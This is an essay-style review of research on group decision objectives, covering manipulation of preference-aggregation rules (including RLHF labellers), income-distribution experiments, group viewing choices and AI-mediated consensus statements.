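### One dishonest labeller

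Training language models on people's pairwise choices raises a similar problem. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that labellers can manipulate two existing methods, one that maximises average satisfaction and one that maximises the minimum. In the paper's example for the first method, a single dishonest labeller makes the result almost as bad as possible for the group. The labeller pretends to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody, and the method provides it at the expense of what the others want.

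Making a method strategyproof, so that no labeller can gain by misreporting, can greatly reduce average satisfaction. Kleine Buening and colleagues use Gibbard and Satterthwaite's theorem to show that such a method must in effect either follow one fixed labeller or choose between two fixed answers. With k labellers, its average satisfaction can therefore be as low as 1/k of the best attainable.

Their compromise is to estimate each labeller's weights, take the median of each weight and choose cautiously to allow for uncertainty in the estimates. Labellers can still gain by lying, but the possible gain shrinks as each labeller provides more comparisons. This guarantee holds only if the model can adjust every feature independently of the others. Average satisfaction also depends on the mean of people's weights, so a rule based on medians can maximise it only where the medians and the means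 favour the same choice. They may favour different choices when a minority has intense preferences.

### From total to largest dissatisfaction

Protecting the most dissatisfied person makes manipulation more likely. *Manipulation of Hamming-based Approval Voting for Multiple Referenda and Committee Elections* (Barrot, Lang and Yokoo, 2017) studies groups that accept or reject several proposals, where a voter's dissatisfaction is the number of proposals on which the result differs from their ballot. Minimising total dissatisfaction is the same as taking a majority vote on each proposal, while minimising the largest dissatisfaction protects whoever disagrees most with the result. If nine voters want to accept two proposals and a tenth wants to reject both, minimising the largest dissatisfaction means accepting only one.

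A voter can exploit a rule that minimises the greatest dissatisfaction. Suppose five voters want to reject both proposals and five want to accept only the second. Either result leaves nobody with a dissatisfaction above 1, and the tie-breaking rule favours accepting the second proposal. One of the voters who want to reject both now pretends to support only the first proposal, which nobody wants. Accepting only the second would then appear to go against this voter on both proposals, so the group rejects both, as the voter wanted. Under separate majority votes, the lie would have changed nothing.

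Barrot and colleagues proved that among rules that give more dissatisfied voters at least as much weight as others, only minimising total dissatisfaction is strategyproof. In their setting, voters can only accept or reject each proposal, so they have no scores to exaggerate. The result therefore does not make the average objective strategyproof in the ten-person example.

They also generated 10,000 random elections for each setting, with 25 voters and three to five proposals, and checked by computer how often at least one voter could gain by lying. Each rule they compared minimises the average dissatisfaction of the most dissatisfied voters, and the size of that group varies by rule from all 25 voters to one. As the group shrinks, the proportion of manipulable elections rises almost in a straight line, from none to a large majority. The pattern was similar when they split the electorate into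 two camps with some undecided voters, except for a slight fall as the group neared one voter.

The weight a rule puts on the most dissatisfied voters only partly explains how manipulable it is. A rule whose weights fall by equal steps puts less emphasis on these voters than one that averages over the more dissatisfied half, but the two were about equally manipulable. Manipulation also became rarer as the number of voters grew.

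These figures count elections in which at least one voter could gain by misreporting if they knew everyone else's ballot. In a secret vote among strangers, few people could work out which false report would help them. But members of families and committees often know what the others want, and with so few voters, one false report is more likely to change the result.

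## Experiments on which objective people choose and accept

Experiments on what people want from a group decision measure different things. Some ask people to choose an objective or a result for a group. Others test whether people accept a result once they have to live with it or can overturn it, and still others ask how satisfied people are or expect to be. The answers can differ because people may choose a rule they later resent, or accept a result they do not much like.

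### Choosing a rule for an unknown income

The best-known experiments on choosing an objective are in Frohlich and Oppenheimer's *Choosing Justice* (1992). They tested which rule for distributing income people choose when they must agree on one before they know their own income. Harsanyi expected people with an equal chance of every position to choose the highest average, and Rawls expected them to choose the highest minimum.

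Each group had five students, who read about four rules: the highest average income, the highest minimum, the highest average with a guaranteed floor, and the highest average with a limit on the gap between richest and poorest. They could propose other rules too. The highest median was not on the list. One practice problem used these household incomes, in thousands of dollars:

| Income class | Distribution 1 | Distribution 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 |
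|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 32 | 28 | 31 | 21 |
| Medium high | 27 | 22 | 24 | 20 |
| Medium | 24 | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Medium low | 13 | 17 | 16 | 16 |
| Low | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| Mean, if the classes are equally large | **21.6** | 20 | 21.2 | 18.2 |

Maximizing the average selects distribution 1, and maximizing the minimum selects distribution 4. A floor of $14,000 rules out distributions 1 and 2 and selects distribution 3. A limit of $15,000 on the gap selects distribution 2.

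The students had to pass a test on the rules. In most versions they then made four practice choices, drew an income class at random and received $1 for every $10,000 of income. After that, the group discussed the rules, for about 25 minutes on average, and voted by secret ballot. If everyone agreed on a rule, the experimenters drew a distribution that fitted it and gave each member a random place in it. Otherwise they drew from all the distributions. The students did not know these distributions in advance.

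Of the 81 groups in the United States, Canada and Poland that reached a decision, 63 (78%) chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, seven chose to limit the gap and only one chose the highest minimum. Another seven groups failed to agree, all in Poland, where the experimenters cut discussion short after five minutes.

Most groups wanted to keep the poorest from destitution without discouraging work or capping what anyone could earn. Some groups chose differently because of how their discussion went. One group chose the highest average after a member insisted on viewing society from above, like "some kind of god". Another group, whose members were about to do paid work together, chose to share everything equally. They said they could trust five people to do their best but would never choose this rule for fifty million.

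### How high a floor?

Groups that chose a floor set it at different levels, from $2,000 to $24,000. The median floor was $10,500 in Florida and Manitoba, $11,850 in Maryland and $21,600 in Warsaw. Groups whose members favoured redistribution set higher floors. This attitude and location together explained 57% of the variation in floors.

The height of the floor matters because a floor can lead to the same choice as maximizing the average or maximizing the minimum. In the practice problem, a floor of $10,500 rules out none of the distributions, so the choice is distribution 1, which has the highest average. A floor of $15,000 leads to distribution 4, which has the highest minimum. In another practice problem, the distribution with the highest average left the lowest class with $6,000, so even a floor of $10,000 would have ruled it out.

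Frohlich and Oppenheimer also varied the presentation by removing all mention of justice, making the practice incomes more unequal, or giving people a $40 credit and having them choose how to share out deductions from it. None of these changes significantly affected the height of the floor, but the comparisons had only three to seven groups on each side and could have missed a moderate effect.

These groups were distributing income, not satisfaction. If each 1% rise in income adds the same amount to a person's satisfaction, average satisfaction is highest under distribution 3, which a $14,000 floor selects. A group that sets a floor on income has therefore rejected the highest average income, but not necessarily the highest average satisfaction. The evidence against the minimum objective is clearer, because almost no group wanted the distribution with the highest minimum income. That distribution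 also has the highest minimum satisfaction, as long as people with the same income are equally satisfied and more income means more satisfaction.

Self-interest could also explain the choice of an income floor. *In front of and behind the veil of ignorance* (Bjerk, 2016) found that people's preferences about redistribution became more extreme as they grew more certain of their own income. Bjerk concludes that most people want redistribution as insurance against bad luck rather than for equality. When nobody knows their future income, a selfish person and a fair-minded one can both have reason to want a floor, so their motives can't be inferred from the group's choice.

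Whether such a choice has any moral weight depends on how well the experiment makes people impartial. Paulo and Pölzler (2020), in *X-Phi and Impartiality Thought Experiments*, argue that a dominant choice can count as evidence for a moral judgement if the method is effective and robust. Frohlich and Oppenheimer offer some evidence that their method meets this condition. The Polish and North American students differed in their finances, ambitions and attitudes to risk, but these differences did not predict which rule a group chose.

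### Later experiments and higher stakes

Later experiments with different methods have also found little support for maximizing the minimum. In *Choosing Inequality*, Wolf and Lenger (2013) found that people in an experimental democracy generally accepted stark inequality as long as there was a strong income floor. *Decisions behind the veil* (2018) reports wide support for utilitarianism and for fair equality of opportunity, with utilitarianism taking priority.

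*Justice, What Money Can Buy*, by Teng, Wang and Yang, reviews many of these experiments. In two where people did not know their own position, only 9% and 13.7% acted in line with maximizing the minimum. *Doing Rawls Justice*, by Michelbach, Scott and colleagues, studied how people judge income distributions when they have to be impartial, and found that share to be 20%.

One criticism is that a few dollars are very different from the life prospects that Rawls had in mind. His argument concerned goods that people need for almost any plan of life, and losing a small laboratory payment deprives nobody of these. Teng and colleagues therefore designed an experiment in which people who received a low payment also lost a useful tool.

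Participants chose how to split points between two people without knowing which one they would be. The most efficient split gave one person 240 points and the other nothing. Each step towards equality took 20 points from the first person and gave 10 to the second, up to a split of 80 each. Afterwards, each person earned 30 points for every slider they moved to the exact middle of a line on a computer screen. In the main version, only people who had received at least 75 points could see a number showing the slider's position, which made the task much easier.

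A majority chose 80 points each, and more than a third still chose this split when losing the tool did less harm. This is stronger support for an equal split than earlier experiments found, but it is not clear evidence for the minimum objective, because equality also tends to maximise the average here. Suppose a person can complete ten sliders with the numbers and five without them. The equal split gives each person 80 + 300 = 380 points. The most efficient split gives one person 240 + 300 = 540 and the other 150, an average of 345. Teng and colleagues calculate that anyone who can complete at least three more sliders with the numbers than without them does better on average by choosing equality. The experiment supports protecting people from losing something they need, which a floor would also do.

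### Living with a floor

Frohlich and Oppenheimer had 28 groups work for their income to test whether people accept a floor after they learn their own position. Three times, members earned money by correcting spelling mistakes in passages by the sociologist Talcott Parsons, and the experimenters then taxed the higher earners to bring everybody else up to the floor. Eighteen groups had chosen their own rule, while the other ten had a floor imposed on them without discussion.

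Support for the floor barely changed, with 68 of 105 students ranking it first before the work began and 66 at the end. People who paid more in tax than they received did not turn against the floor. Their average satisfaction with the rule at the end was 4.00, against 3.71 for people who received more than they paid, a difference that could be due to chance.

Having a say seemed to affect satisfaction at first. Before the work began, satisfaction averaged 3.94 in groups that had chosen the floor and 3.33 in groups that had not, but only 15 people in the latter groups answered at that stage. By the end, the averages were 3.90 and 3.60, and the difference was no longer significant.

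Productivity rose from 5.8 to 7.0 corrections per person in the groups that chose their rule, but only from 5.7 to 6.0 in the groups with an imposed floor. People who received transfers in the groups that chose gained the most, from 3.7 to 5.4. So there was no sign that a guaranteed income made people stop working, at least over three short tasks. The cause of the gain is less certain, because the other groups missed both the discussion and the vote, and either could have made the difference. Frohlich and Oppenheimer reply that discussion alone should have had an immediate effect, whereas the two sets of groups were equally productive in the first round.

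The experiment shows that people can accept a floor in practice, but not that they accept it more readily than another objective, because no group had the highest average or the highest minimum imposed on it.

### Dividing money with known positions

Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel (2004) studied simpler choices, in which people knew their own position and picked one of several ways to divide money. Teng and colleagues report that participants were slightly more likely to choose the division with the highest minimum than the most efficient one. Engelmann and Strobel concluded that a mixture of selfishness, concern for the total and concern for the worst-off could explain the choices.

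Ernst Fehr, Michael Naef and Klaus Schmidt objected in 2006 that the participants were students of economics and business. In their own experiments, people from other fields cared much less about efficiency. This makes it hard to infer from student samples how much weight the public would give the average and the minimum.

The procedure also affects what people choose. Teng and colleagues describe an experiment by Kaisa Herne and Maria Suojanen in which 60% of participants chose the option with the highest minimum when they knew their positions and failing to agree was very costly. Few did so when they did not know their positions. Requiring unanimity may partly explain this, because it lets the worst-off person hold out for a better result. If so, the group's choice reflects bargaining power as well as a view about fairness.

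### Three television viewers

Masthoff studied choices about enjoyment instead of money. In the first experiment, 39 computing students saw how three viewers had rated ten video clips from 1 (really hate) to 10 (really like). The students chose which clips the viewers should watch together if there was time for one clip, then two, and so on up to seven.

| Clip | John | Adam | Mary | Mean | Median | Minimum |
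|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 7.0 | **10** | 1 |
| B | 4 | 9 | 5 | 6.0 | 5 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4.3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7.3 | 7 | 6 |
| E | 10 | 7 | 9 | **8.7** | 9 | 7 |
| F | 9 | 9 | 8 | **8.7** | 9 | **8** |
| G | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5.7 | 6 | 5 |
| H | 8 | 9 | 6 | 7.7 | 8 | 6 |
| I | 10 | 3 | 7 | 6.7 | 7 | 3 |
| J | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7.3 | 8 | 6 |

The median objective selects A, which John and Mary love and Adam hates. The average objective ties E with F, and the minimum objective selects F.

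All but three of the students chose F for a single clip. Two chose E, one was happy with either, and nobody chose A. This counts against the median, at least when a third of the group would be miserable. It doesn't show whether the students favored the average or the minimum, because F is best on both.

Those two objectives give the same first five clips, E, F, H, D and J, but in a different order. For the sixth, the average adds A and the minimum adds G, which nobody strongly likes or dislikes. Seven students followed the average throughout and five followed the minimum throughout, while another six followed the minimum until the last clip. Five more used the average but left out clips that somebody strongly disliked, which is the same idea as a floor. Many of the remaining students also avoided clips that would make one viewer miserable.

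Some students ranked options in ways that none of the three objectives would. Eight put G, rated 6, 6 and 5, ahead of D, rated 6, 9 and 7, although D is at least as good for everyone and better for two viewers. Two of the eight explained that they looked at how far apart the ratings were. In all, ten students violated the Pareto condition in some way, apparently because they cared more about equality than enjoyment.

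For half the students, Adam was an 81-year-old grandfather and the other two were around thirty. Masthoff expected these students to defer to Adam, but their choices did not differ significantly from the other students'.

### Choosing for others and predicting satisfaction

In the second experiment, 22 university staff imagined watching a list of clips with two friends. They predicted how satisfied they and each friend would be, on a scale from 1 to 7. The clip ratings were the same as before, with the participant in John's place. Each participant judged three lists, so only seven or eight people judged each list.

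Four of the lists contained the same five clips and differed mainly in the sixth.

| Rule | Sixth clip | Ratings of that clip (John, Adam, Mary) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | A | 10, 1, 10 |
| Product of the ratings | I | 10, 3, 7 |
| Average without strongly disliked clips | B | 4, 9, 5 |
| Minimum | G | 6, 6, 5 |

The list based on the product (the Nash welfare rule) did best. Everyone who judged it gave all three viewers a score of at least 4, the middle of the scale, and each viewer's average was above 5. The lists based on the average, with or without the disliked clips, also left no viewer dissatisfied on average. The list based on the minimum did worse, and Masthoff dropped that rule from further study. Participants often pointed out that Mary would miss A, her favourite.

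This is weak evidence against the minimum objective, because it depends largely on one clip. Participants also expected Mary to be significantly less satisfied with the list that included G than with the one that included B, although she had rated both clips 5. They may have thought that she would mind less if at least Adam enjoyed the clip, or the difference may be due to the small number of participants.

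The two experiments still point to a difference between choosing and being satisfied. Many people try to avoid misery when they choose for others, but people predicting how satisfied somebody will be pay more attention to whether that person gets a favourite. Neither experiment measured how satisfied people were after watching anything.

### Which rule suits which group

Larger studies have since compared the same rules. In *Evaluating explainable social choice-based aggregation strategies for group recommendation*, Barile, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked people to rate how fair a group recommendation was, how much consensus it would find in the group and how satisfying it was. In the first study, 399 people each judged one of five rules, including the average and the minimum. Ratings differed significantly between the rules on all three measures.

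The second study, with 288 people, varied how much the group's members agreed. In a uniform group, everybody had similar tastes, and in a divergent group, few did. A coalitional group had two opposing blocs, and a minority group had one member who disagreed with the rest.

The average did best in divergent groups, and Barile and colleagues suggest using it when the pattern of disagreement is unclear. In coalitional and uniform groups, a rule that lets members pick items in turn did well. Choosing the item with the highest single rating worked well when tastes were uniform but was the worst rule when one member disagreed with the rest. This makes sense because one member's favourite is likely to suit the others only if they have similar tastes.

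The ten people choosing between A, B and C are a coalitional group, so the result supports taking turns if they have several decisions to make. It is less useful for a single decision, where they can't take turns.

In both studies, explaining how a rule worked made no difference to how people judged its recommendations. An earlier study by Thi Ngoc Trang Tran and colleagues found that explanations of the average and of majority-based rules helped most. But it always tested an explanation together with the rule it described, so people may have been responding to the rule rather than the explanation.

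People's scores can also change over a series of choices. In Masthoff's last experiment, students rated news items, imagined watching one about a deadly fire at their university, and then rated the other items again. The average rating of an earthquake report fell from 5.47 to 4.00, and every student changed at least one rating. A group that calculates its whole sequence from the original scores may therefore choose badly by the end.

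### The value of agreement

Whether people accept a result may also depend on the rule that produced it, not just on the result itself. This is hard to study because different rules usually produce different results. Louis, Núñez and Xefteris (2018), in *Beyond Outcomes*, avoided this problem by comparing two rules that should lead to the same result but give voters opposite incentives.

In one experiment, 90 students at the University of Cyprus worked in groups of three to agree on a number from 1 to 100. Each member had an ideal number and earned 100 points minus the distance between their ideal and the result. Half the students used the mean, where each member proposed one number and the result was the average. The other half used median approval, where each member approved a range of numbers and the result was the median of all the approvals.

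Suppose the three ideals are 10, 40 and 90. Under the mean, the first member proposes 0 and the third proposes 100 to pull the result their way. The second can then get exactly 40 by proposing 20, so the group chooses a number that nobody proposed. Under median approval, the first member approves 0 to 40, the second 0 to 60 and the third 40 to 100. These ranges have a total length of 160, and half of that length lies below 40, so the result is again 40, which all three members approved.

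Median approval and the mean produced similar results in practice, as they do in theory. Groups achieved 95.3% of the highest possible total payoff under median approval and 94.9% under the mean. Members approved the group's result about 80% of the time under median approval. Under the mean, members' proposals were on average about a third of the scale away from the group's result.

The experimenters then gave everyone an unexpected chance to overturn these decisions. Each member proposed a new number, and the computer picked one of the three at random. A selfish person would propose their own ideal. Students did this 65% of the time after using the mean, but only 41% of the time after using median approval. The others mostly proposed something between their ideal and the earlier result. On average, students gave the earlier result a weight of about 26% in their proposals after median approval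 and 9% after the mean.

The difference came from how closely a person's own vote had matched the result. Once Louis and colleagues accounted for this, neither the rule nor the other members' votes had any further effect. The researchers suggest that people like to be consistent with what they have already endorsed.

The experiment gives a group a reason to prefer procedures in which people end up voting for the result. But it measured acceptance, not satisfaction, and someone who approves a wide range of numbers may not be happy with all of them. It also isn't evidence for maximising median satisfaction, because median approval takes the median of people's votes on a line rather than of their satisfaction, and its result here was the same as the mean's.

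### Statements for groups that disagree

Language models let researchers test objectives on options that nobody listed in advance. Michiel Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) asked small groups for their written opinions on moral and political questions. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might support, and a second model predicted how much each member would like each draft. The system then ranked the drafts by a welfare function, which could be the average, the minimum or something in between.

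Participants preferred the system's top statement to those of a similar model without the ranking step. In more than 65% of comparisons, they also preferred it to the best opinion written by a group member. When the system drafted a statement from only some members' opinions, the members it left out were more likely to disagree with the result. These findings support taking everyone's predicted preferences into account, but the main comparisons did not test different objectives against each other.

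Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) tested a successor, the Habermas Machine, with more than 5,700 people in Britain. The system predicts how each group member would rank the drafts and combines the rankings using the Schulze method, which selects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It therefore no longer needs scores that are comparable between people. Members also criticised the first statement, and the system revised it in response.

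Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time and rated its statements as clearer and less biased. Group members' views tended to be closer together after the discussion. The statements followed the majority's position but also included the minority's criticisms. This suggests that a group can sometimes reduce the conflict between objectives by writing a better option instead of choosing among the ones it started with.
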